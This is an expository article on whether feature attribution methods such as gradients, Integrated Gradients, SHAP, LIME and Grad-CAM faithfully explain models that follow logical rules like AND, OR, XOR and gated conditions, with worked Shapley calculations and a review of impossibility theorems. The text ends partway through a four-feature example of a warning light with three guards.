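# Whether feature attribution methods faithfully explain different kinds of model reasoning

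## Attribution methods, faithfulness and kinds of reasoning

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It gives each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the numbers usually appear as highlighted pixels, called a saliency map.

A classifier trained to detect baseball bats in photographs can reach high accuracy by relying on the hitter and the glove, which often appear with a bat, and ignoring the bat itself. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) uses this example to show that the correct saliency map depends on what the model relies on. For this model, the map should highlight the hitter and the glove but not the bat, even though that would look wrong to nearly everyone. The map would still not show whether the model needs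 the hitter and the glove together or accepts either one alone, because the same two highlighted regions could represent either case.

### How the methods compute their scores

The earliest gradient-based method uses the gradient itself, which is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Their saliency map shows the absolute value of each derivative. A common variant, input times gradient, multiplies the derivative by the feature's own value, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial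 x_i$.

Gradients fail as attributions where the model's output has leveled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model with one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so using it as the attribution gives the model's only feature no credit.

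Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(p(t)\bigr)\,dt, \qquad p(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $p(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the path, and $\partial_i f$ is the derivative with respect to feature $i$. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance from the baseline to the input is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Most authors call this property completeness, though "additivity to the output" describes it more exactly. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient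 evaluations along the path are usually enough to approximate the average gradient.

Shapley values reach the same total by another route. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a model, one starts at the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and notes how far the output jumps as each feature arrives. The jump can depend on which features came earlier, so a feature's Shapley value is its average jump over all possible orders. Writing $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $d$ for the number of features,

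$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned this into SHAP, a widely used method that sets $v(S)$ to the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so the exact sum is generally infeasible to compute beyond about 20 features. SHAP software therefore estimates the values, for instance by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of sets.

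LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), treats the model as a black box and fits a simpler one to it. It makes many altered copies of the input, deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the attribution scores.

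Another family of methods propagates the output backwards through the network layer by layer. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each neuron distributes its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. Under the basic rule, a neuron that received 3 units from one source and 1 from another returns three quarters of its relevance to the first. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which works with differences from a baseline. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline, and at each neuron with a single input it replaces the derivative with the ratio of the observed changes in output and input, $\Delta y / \Delta x$. On the flat function above, that ratio is one half and the change in $x$ is 2, so the feature again gets its full score of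 1. Shrikumar and a separate group of researchers had shown that the original LRP rules are equivalent to input times gradient, up to a scaling factor and ignoring adjustments for numerical stability.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, and never goes back as far as the pixels. It stops at the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, add up the weighted grids, and keep only the positive part:

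$$L = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Enlarged to the size of the photograph, this gives a blurry patch of heat. The values do not sum to the output.

### What the baseline does

An attribution score measures how much a feature contributed compared with a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues liken this to blame, because blaming a cause for an outcome implicitly compares the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. Their baseline is a black picture for images and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and for DNA they use shuffled copies of the sequence under study. Input times gradient has a built-in baseline of all zeros, and LIME's grey patches act much like a baseline. The plain gradient has no baseline because it describes only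 the model's behavior very close to the input.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, with an input where both equal 1. Integrated Gradients gives each feature half the credit when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives all of it to the second feature when the baseline is (1, 0). Both results are correct, because each explains the change in output from a different baseline. The baseline can also hide features that the model uses. Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline. If a classifier relied heavily on a black glove, the glove would be missing from the map.

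SHAP faces a similar difficulty. It can replace an "absent" feature with values chosen regardless of the rest of the input, or average over the values likely to accompany what remains. Sarpong and Commey note that these two approaches are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. Hitters and gloves are not independent, so blanking out the hitter and keeping the glove may produce a picture unlike anything in the training data. The model's output on such a picture is an unreliable guide to its output on real photographs.

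### Faithful, plausible, accurate

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves or computes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. They argue that it matters because people act on explanations. A clinician may use one to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may use one to find the spurious feature behind an error. A spurious feature is one that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. In the United States, a lender who refuses a loan must state the actual principal reasons. How to measure faithfulness is less settled, and Shanklin and colleagues show that existing measures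 can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

"Behaves or computes" covers two different things, because two models can behave identically but compute their outputs differently. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks with identical outputs on every input, and both DeepLIFT and LRP gave the two networks different attributions. They count this as a defect. Someone studying the networks' internal computation might not, but it is a defect when the question is which rule a model follows, because two models that always agree follow the same rule.

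Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausibility from faithfulness in 2020. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates the distinction, plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, and it comes in degrees. The map with the dark bat is faithful but implausible. Making explanations more plausible also does not necessarily improve the model. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares explanation-guided training methods in a setting with planted shortcuts. The training objectives that acted directly on the attributions improved plausibility most, a different objective most reduced models' reliance on the shortcuts, and neither kind of improvement implied the other.

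Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is separate from the faithfulness of an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. So the model was accurate on that data for reasons that would not carry over to other data. The explanation looked absurd but was useful because it exposed those reasons.

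Selvaraju and colleagues report a similar case with images. Their classifier for doctors and nurses did well on images from the search engine that supplied its training data, but its test accuracy was only 82%. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, the retrained model reached 90% on a more balanced test set. This is decent evidence that the first model used gender, but weaker evidence that it relied on the exact pixels the maps highlighted, since balancing the data would have helped whichever sign of gender the model used.

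This is a problem for the "pointing game", a popular way of grading saliency maps that checks whether the highlighted region falls on the object named by the label. The idea behind it is long-standing. Simonyan and colleagues expected high-gradient pixels to lie on the object and entered their maps in an object-finding contest. Selvaraju and colleagues counted finding the target object as part of a good visual explanation, though they tested faithfulness separately.

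If the bat classifier relies on the hitter and the glove, a faithful map graded this way fails because it doesn't highlight the bat. A map of the bat passes, even though a program that found bats without ever using the classifier could have drawn it. The grade measures faithfulness only if the model relies on the bat, which is what the map was supposed to show. Kim and colleagues describe this as confounding the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model. They instead train a model to follow a chosen rule, check that it does, and judge the maps against that known reasoning.

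### Kinds of rule

Pointing games also assume that one region of the image matters, but many rules depend on several features at once. A few basic types of rule will recur.

| Rule | When the output is positive | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | One particular feature is present | A smoke alarm sounds when there is smoke |
| Conjunctive (AND) | All of several features are present | A safe-deposit box opens with the bank's key and the customer's key |
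| Disjunctive (OR) | At least one of several features is present | A car's cabin light comes on when any door is open |
| Exclusive-or (XOR) | Exactly one of two features is present | Two switches control a stairway light, and flipping either one reverses it |
| Conditional | One feature, the gate, decides which other feature counts | A television's selector decides whether the picture depends on the games console or the aerial |

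The bat classifier could use several kinds of reasoning. It might rely on the bat alone, or require both a hitter and a glove. Kim and colleagues also describe a conditional version, in which the model relies on the glove when a hitter is present and on the bat otherwise.

Every rule in the table except the single-feature one contains an interaction, an effect of features together that is not the sum of their separate effects. Attribution scores are built to be summed. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and the Shapley methods all share one form of explanation,

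$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \dots + \phi_d z_d$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. In this form, adding the glove changes the result by the same amount, $\phi_{\text{glove}}$, whatever else is in the picture. Under an AND rule, adding the glove changes the output by 1 when the hitter is there and by 0 when the hitter is not. No single number equals both, so no set of scores can reproduce the rule across all four combinations of hitter and glove. OR, XOR and conditional rules run into the same wall.

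This arithmetic doesn't settle whether the scores are faithful. A defender of attribution can reply that the scores were only meant to account for one output on one input, not to reproduce the rule. On that view, a method succeeds if it gives credit to the features the model used and none to the rest. A more demanding reader wants to learn from the scores whether the hitter and the glove were both needed or either would have been enough. Can one number per feature represent a rule about combinations in either sense? The inventors of the methods acknowledged the risk. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues ended their paper by conceding that they had not addressed interactions between features "or the logic employed by the network".

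## What the scores say about small logical rules

Rules on two or three features are small enough to work through by hand. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a photograph contains a hitter and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be defined the same way for a glove. The photograph to explain contains both, so the input is (1, 1). The baseline is an empty scene, (0, 0). In the Shapley calculations, each feature keeps its baseline value until it is added, a version that *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls Baseline Shapley.

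### Three rules, one explanation

Under AND, if the hitter comes first, the output stays at 0 until the glove raises it to 1, so the glove gets the full credit of 1. In the other order, the hitter gets it. Each feature's score is its average credit over the two orders, which is 1/2.

Under OR, the first feature added raises the output to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each again scores 1/2.

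If the rule outputs the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, the features don't interact. Each feature adds 1/2 whether it is added first or second, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2), as they were for the previous two rules.

A little algebra shows why. Write $c$ for the output when exactly one of the two features is present. The Shapley value of either feature is then

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(c - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

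The three rules differ only in the value of $c$, which is 0 for AND, 1 for OR and 1/2 for the average. This value cancels when the scores are calculated.

XOR differs because its output at (1, 1) is 0. Adding a feature first raises the output by 1, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so both features score 0. A model that always outputs 0 would get the same scores.

Integrated Gradients needs outputs for inputs between 0 and 1, which a logical rule does not define. A natural choice is the rule's multilinear form, a polynomial that matches the rule at every 0/1 input and contains no squares or higher powers. This form is $x_1x_2$ for AND, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ for OR, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ for the average and $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ for XOR. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal $t$, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $t$ for AND, $1 - t$ for OR, 1/2 for the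 average and $1 - 2t$ for XOR. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which are the Shapley values.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values match here because they agree on every multilinear function. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) credits Sun and Sundararajan with noting this in 2011. The two methods can disagree on other functions, such as the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which also behaves as AND on 0/1 inputs. At the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. Shrikumar and colleagues thought giving all the credit to one input was misleading, since both affect the minimum.

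### The gradient and saturation

The plain gradient does separate the rules. These are the scores at (1, 1), using the multilinear forms:

| Rule | Shapley values and Integrated Gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| AND | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| OR | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) |
| Plain average | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| XOR | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

For a multilinear form, the derivative with respect to a feature equals the drop in output when only that feature is removed. When both features are present, removing either one lowers the output of AND from 1 to 0 but doesn't change the output of OR, because the other feature is still there.

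OR's two zeros are an example of saturation, the same leveling off that made the gradient zero for the one-feature function $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that computes $y = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, which is OR on 0/1 inputs. At (1, 1) the gradient is zero for both features, and blanking out either one alone doesn't change the output. A feature gets no gradient when another can substitute for it. Here each feature can substitute for the other, so the saliency map is blank, as it would be for a model that outputs 1 for every photograph.

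DeepLIFT restores the missing credit. Between the baseline and the input, the quantity $1 - x_1 - x_2$ falls by 2 and the output rises by 1, so each feature gets half a point. But DeepLIFT also gives (1/2, 1/2) to a network that computes AND as $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, so the scores no longer distinguish the two rules.

The gradient's success is also fragile. A confident classifier might compute AND as $\sigma(20(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its output is nearly 0 with one feature and nearly 1 with both. At (1, 1) the curve has flattened and each gradient is about 0.001, so the map for AND is nearly blank, like the map for OR. Even with the multilinear form, a rule that is positive when both features are present or both are absent has the same output and gradient at (1, 1) as AND.

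### A rule with a gate

In Kim and colleagues' conditional bat classifier, the hitter is the gate. Write $g$ for the hitter, $a$ for the glove and $b$ for the bat. The rule is

$$f(g, a, b) = g\,a + (1 - g)\,b$$

Suppose the photograph contains all three features. Because the hitter is present, the model relies on the glove and outputs 1. Three features can be added in six different orders, and each row below shows how much the output changes as each feature is added.

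| Order of arrival | Hitter | Glove | Bat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitter, glove, bat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hitter, bat, glove | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Glove, hitter, bat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Glove, bat, hitter | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bat, hitter, glove | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bat, glove, hitter | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **0** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

In the fifth row, the bat alone makes the output positive. Adding the hitter makes the output depend on the glove instead, so it drops to 0 until the glove is added. The hitter therefore gets −1 in this row, which cancels its +1 in the third row.

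Integrated Gradients gives the same result. The derivatives are $a - b$ for the hitter, $g$ for the glove and $1 - g$ for the bat. Along the path these equal 0, $t$ and $1 - t$, which integrate to 0, 1/2 and 1/2.

So the gate scores zero, and the bat scores as high as the glove even though it is on the branch the model didn't take. A model that ignored hitters and required both the glove and the bat, or accepted either one, would get the same scores. The gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (0, 1, 0), which identifies the right branch but also gives the gate zero, as if the model relied on the glove alone.

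The hitter's score of 0 can be defended, because with both the glove and the bat in the picture, the output is 1 whether or not there is a hitter. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, offer a sharper test. They call a set of features sufficient if holding those features at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever the other features do. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped without making it insufficient. There are two such sets here, the hitter with the glove and the glove with the bat. By this test the hitter is relevant, so its score of 0 is misleading. The bat is also relevant, as a backup, so its half point is harder to dismiss than it first seems. But the glove and the bat have equal scores even though the glove is in both sets and the bat is in only one.

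Removing the bat from the photograph changes the input to (1, 1, 0). The bat now equals its baseline value and scores 0. With $b = 0$ the rule reduces to $g\,a$, so Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the gradient is (1, 1, 0). All three methods would give the same scores for a model that required a hitter and a glove and never used the bat. The hitter seems irrelevant in the first photograph and essential in the second, though the model hasn't changed.

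Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, found the same problem in a hypothetical program that scores film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the program returns 0.9 at its first step and never checks for "nice". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", so "nice" scores about three times as high as "very", which the program needed to return 0.9.

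### Changing the reference

The all-zero baseline is only one choice. Another is to compare the photograph with all four combinations of hitter and glove, each equally likely, which is called a uniform background. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved that a Shapley value against a set of references is the average of the values against each one, which makes the calculation short. The hitter's scores at (1, 1) are:

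| Reference | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither present | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Hitter only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Glove only | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3/8** | **1/8** | **−1/4** |

By symmetry, the glove has the same scores. The SHAP documentation reports the same values (0.375, 0.125 and −0.25). The plain average gives each feature a score of 0.25, so all four rules now have different scores.

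AND and OR still divide the total score equally between the two features, but their totals differ. The scores now sum to the output minus its average over the background. AND is positive for one of the four combinations, so its scores sum to 3/4. OR is positive for three of the four, so its scores sum to 1/4, or 1/8 per feature. A score of 1/8 doesn't identify the rule as OR, however, because AND also gives 1/8 per feature if the background contains each feature independently about 87% of the time, which raises the average output to 3/4.

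Real backgrounds are rarely uniform, and this also changes how credit is divided between features. Merrick and Taly consider a moving company whose model recommends hiring only applicants who are male and lift well, which is an AND rule. In their population, 10% of applicants are women who lift poorly, 40% are men who lift poorly, 50% are men who lift well, and no women lift well. For a man who lifts well, KernelSHAP, the sampling version of SHAP, gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, although the rule requires both equally. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a small score for being male because most of the references are also men.

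The uniform background helps only partly with the conditional rule. At (1, 1, 1), the glove, which is the branch in use, now scores highest at 3/8. The bat scores 1/8, and the hitter, which is the gate, still scores 0. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a worse case. Their model outputs 1 whenever its first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is 3/2 if the second is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0. At the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output. The average output is 3/4, and learning the first feature moves it to 1, a gain of 1/4. If the second feature comes first, the average rises to 5/4, and the first feature then brings it down to 1, a loss of 1/4. The gain and loss cancel, so the first feature scores 0, while the second, which has no effect on the output when the first is 1, scores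 1/4.

Cancellation of this kind also occurs in trained models. Merrick and Taly explained a model's forecast of hourly bicycle rentals. When they averaged the scores over references drawn from the data, the hour of the day scored only 3, while temperature scored 47. But in more than 60% of the comparisons with single references, the hour had the largest score of any feature, positive in some and negative in others.

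### The reply that scores only divide credit

A defender of attribution can accept this arithmetic and reply that Shapley values measure how much of the change from the baseline belongs to each feature. They are the only division of the total that treats interchangeable features alike, gives nothing to a feature that never changes the output, and stays consistent when two models are added together. Under both AND and OR, the hitter and the glove play equal parts in taking the output from 0 to 1, so half each is a fair division. Sarpong and Commey add that when two methods disagree, the question of which is correct usually comes down to which such properties one prefers.

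Some evidence suggests that people share credit this way. Lundberg and Lee told participants about three people who were paid according to the highest score any of them achieved, with scores of 5, 4 and 0. According to Camburu and colleagues, every participant divided the money 3, 2 and 0, as Shapley values do, but the paper doesn't give the number of participants or their instructions.

The reply is valid for what it claims, but people mostly want scores so they can draw other conclusions. Scores of (1/2, 1/2) don't show how much the output would fall without the glove. It would fall by half under the plain average, to 0 under AND, and not at all under OR. The scores also don't show that the model needed the glove, since under OR it didn't, or that the glove would have been enough by itself, since under AND it wouldn't have been. A score of 0 doesn't show that the model ignored a feature,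 as XOR and the gate demonstrate, and a high score doesn't show that a feature is on the branch the model took.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the game behind the scores does not match the purposes people propose for them. They advise against using it except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear meaning. They also show that the scores can depend on what counts as a feature. If one column of a table duplicates another, listing the copy as a separate feature changes the other features' scores under the version of SHAP that averages over likely values.

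Camburu and colleagues suggest showing minimal sufficient subsets, the smallest groups of features that produce the output alone, next to the scores. These subsets distinguish OR from AND, because either the hitter or the glove is enough under OR, while AND needs both. But they don't distinguish AND from the plain average, which also needs both features to reach its full output of 1. The subsets can also leave out features that matter. In another of their examples, a program adds up opinions on a beer's appearance, smell and taste, and a good smell exactly offsets a bad taste, so the minimal subset contains only the words about appearance. Methods that score pairs of features as well as single ones distinguish AND, OR and the average more directly.

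### Scores from many inputs

For two features, adding the scores from one more photograph is enough to tell AND, OR, XOR and the average apart. If that photograph shows only a hitter and the baseline is all zeros, AND gives (0, 0), OR gives (1, 0) and the average gives (1/2, 0). XOR also gives (1, 0), but its scores at (1, 1) already distinguish it from OR. SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* works through an OR case like this, using a simulated shipwreck in which every woman and child survives. For a young boy, compared with a background of those who died, being young gets all the credit.

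In general, the scores for a complete set of inputs identify the rule, because they sum to the model's output on each input. However, the outputs alone would also identify it. In the hitter-only photograph, for example, the three models output 0, 1 and 1/2, which is enough to distinguish them without an attribution method. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses outputs this way for models that take both images and text, comparing the model's answer to both inputs with its answer to each alone. If each alone gives the same answer as the pair, either was enough, and if neither does, the model needed both.

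Scores from many inputs can still reveal that some interaction exists. With a fixed baseline and no interactions, a feature gets the same score in every photograph where it is present. Under the conditional rule, the hitter scores 0 when the glove and the bat are both present, 1/2 with the glove alone, and −1/2 with the bat alone. Comparing these three scores shows that the hitter's effect depends on something else.

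The photographs needed are hard to get. If hitters always appear with gloves in the available data, every attribution will be (1/2, 1/2), and even a thousand of them will not distinguish AND from OR. Someone would have to edit the glove out, which again means relying on the model's output for an unnatural picture. The number of inputs in a complete set also doubles with each extra feature, as does the number of terms in the Shapley sum.

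## What has been proved about the limits of attribution

A hand-picked rule on two or three features can show that attribution scores mislead, but not whether the problem is general. Several groups have proved broader results, most of which show that, for a given kind of attribution, there exist models whose scores mislead. These proofs don't show how often the scores fail on the models people actually train. Finding that out takes counting or experiments.

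### Forecasting a small change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that using a feature's score to predict how the output will change with that feature can be no better than random guessing. People often make such predictions, expecting the output to rise with a feature that has a high score and to stay the same when they change a feature with a score near zero. For example, Liu and colleagues concluded in a 2021 analysis of cancer trials that eligibility rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the survival result.

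They set the problem up as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature varies within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value and the others stay fixed. There are two candidate answers, say "it rises" and "it falls". The user sees only the attribution scores and picks one, perhaps with the help of a coin. Specificity is the probability of a right answer when the first candidate is true, and sensitivity is the same probability for the second, each for the worst model of its kind. Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 on both. Someone who always answers "it rises" gets 1 and 0. The theorem is that no way of reading the scores does better than these two:

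$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties. The first is that the feature scores add up to the model's output. The second is linearity, which means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough along the path. The plain gradient and LIME don't have both, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

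The feature must also take a range of values, and part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must include functions that follow either candidate near the input and consist of straight pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The proof constructs models that differ in exactly the respect the user asks about but have the same scores. Suppose a model predicts the benefit of a drug from the dose alone. The patient takes 50 mg and the baseline is 0 mg. With only one feature, additivity fixes the score as the output at 50 mg minus the output at 0 mg. Here are three such models, with straight lines between the points:

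| Model | 0 mg | 40 mg | 50 mg | 60 mg | Score of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 1 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.40 |

A slightly higher dose would help under A and do harm under B, but A and B have the same score. A and C are identical from 40 mg to 60 mg, yet their scores have opposite signs. The score depends only on the two ends of the path, and a flexible model can behave in any way between them.

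When the baseline is a distribution of inputs, one can adjust the slope outside the neighbourhood until the function's average over the baseline produces the desired score. Linearity then extends the result to models with many features, because the other features' functions can be set to zero. The user has to treat two models with the same scores alike, so any gain in accuracy on one is a loss on the other.

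None of these models contains an interaction, so the theorem doesn't explain why AND and OR get the same scores. It concerns a separate problem, which arises when the output depends nonlinearly on a single feature. This can't happen with a feature that is only ever 0 or 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three tasks. The first is to tell whether the output responds to a tiny change in a feature. For a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient is always right, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing. The second is recourse, which means advising people how to change a decision about them, for example by telling them whether a higher or lower value of some feature would improve their chance of a loan. The third is to find spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, by telling whether the output changes at all when the feature does.

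The theorem is a worst-case result, so one misleading pair of models is enough to prove it. The construction yields infinitely many such pairs, but these could still be a tiny share of the models that training produces.

The paper also gives an average-case result for the curves $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. It states that at $x = 1$ the score and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of the curves. However, the proof drops a term that vanishes only if the baseline averages zero, and the range can fail when it doesn't. For $n = 2$, the signs differ for about 31% of the curves with a baseline split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, but for only about 2% with a baseline fixed at 0.8, close to the input.

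Their experiments are better evidence about trained models. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the effects about as well as chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images every method, including the gradient, was close to chance, so those results are not specific to SHAP and Integrated Gradients. So "usually fails" fairly describes how SHAP and Integrated Gradients did at predicting the effects of small changes in these tests. The tests didn't measure whether the two methods divide credit sensibly.

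An alternative is to skip attribution and query the model directly. To test whether a watermark matters, one can change its pixels at random many times and check whether the output changes. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, any real effect must extend over a range of pixel values. Each query then has some minimum chance of detecting the effect, and the chance that every query misses it shrinks quickly as queries are added. In one example, the watermark has ten pixels, each of which can change by 5%, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in the output. About 20,000 queries detect more than 90% of such effects with no false alarms.

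The computation required grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, and the user has to state the question exactly before starting. Some questions need little computation, though. For example, one edited photograph is enough to tell AND from OR.

### Which scores do forecast small changes

The gradient's success at the first task has a general explanation. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) studied classifiers that are differentiable, meaning they have a gradient everywhere, and whose features are continuous. They call a method locally qualitatively faithful if the sign of each non-zero score correctly predicts how small changes in the feature affect the output. If the score is positive, raising the feature slightly must raise the output and lowering it slightly must lower the output; if the score is negative, the reverse must hold.

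The gradient has this property. They proved that if any other method has it, the method's score and the gradient never have opposite signs.

A stricter definition covers the size of the scores. A feature's score times the change in that feature must approximate the change in the output, with an error that shrinks faster than the change in the feature. Only the gradient meets this requirement, because the requirement is practically the definition of a derivative.

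The sign theorem constrains only non-zero scores, so a method that gives every feature a score of zero satisfies it. The theorem also covers only slight changes to a feature, and these may have to be very small. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a classifier that computes $\sigma(x^2)$ and so flags values far from zero in either direction, much as a health model might flag both low and high body weight. At $x = -0.5$ the output is 0.56 and the gradient is negative. Raising $x$ to 0 lowers the output to 0.50, consistent with the gradient, but raising it to 1 increases the output to 0.73, so no non-zero score correctly indicates the direction of the effect for changes of every size.

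A gradient can be faithful in this sense and still be useless for predicting the effect of removing a feature. The confident AND classifier's near-zero gradients are correct, since a small change to either feature barely changes the output, but they don't show what happens when the glove disappears from the photograph.

Potyka and colleagues also compared several methods with the weights of logistic regression models on three datasets. LIME ranked the features almost exactly as the weights did, with rank correlations between 0.98 and 1.00. SHAP's correlations were 0.17, −0.07 and 0.27. They conclude that SHAP can be unfaithful even to a model this simple. However, the gap is probably largely because SHAP measures something different from the weights. For a purely linear model, it multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average, so a heavily weighted feature scores zero for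 a person whose value is average. These scores reasonably explain why that person's output differs from the average output, but they are a poor guide to the weights.

### Irrelevant features with the largest scores

Small changes make sense for a dose but hardly for a glove, which is either in the photograph or not. For yes-or-no features, Huang and Marques-Silva based their critique on their test of relevance, which counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. The gate in the conditional bat classifier is relevant by this test but scores 0, and an irrelevant feature can get the largest score.

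One of their four-feature examples works like a warning light on a machine with three guards. Each guard is either closed or open. The light comes on if the power is on and exactly one guard is open. The output is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off.

| Guards closed | Ways this can happen | Light with the power off | Light with the power on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | Off | **Off** |
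| Two | 3 | Off | On |
| One | 3 | Off | Off |
| None | 1 | Off | Off |

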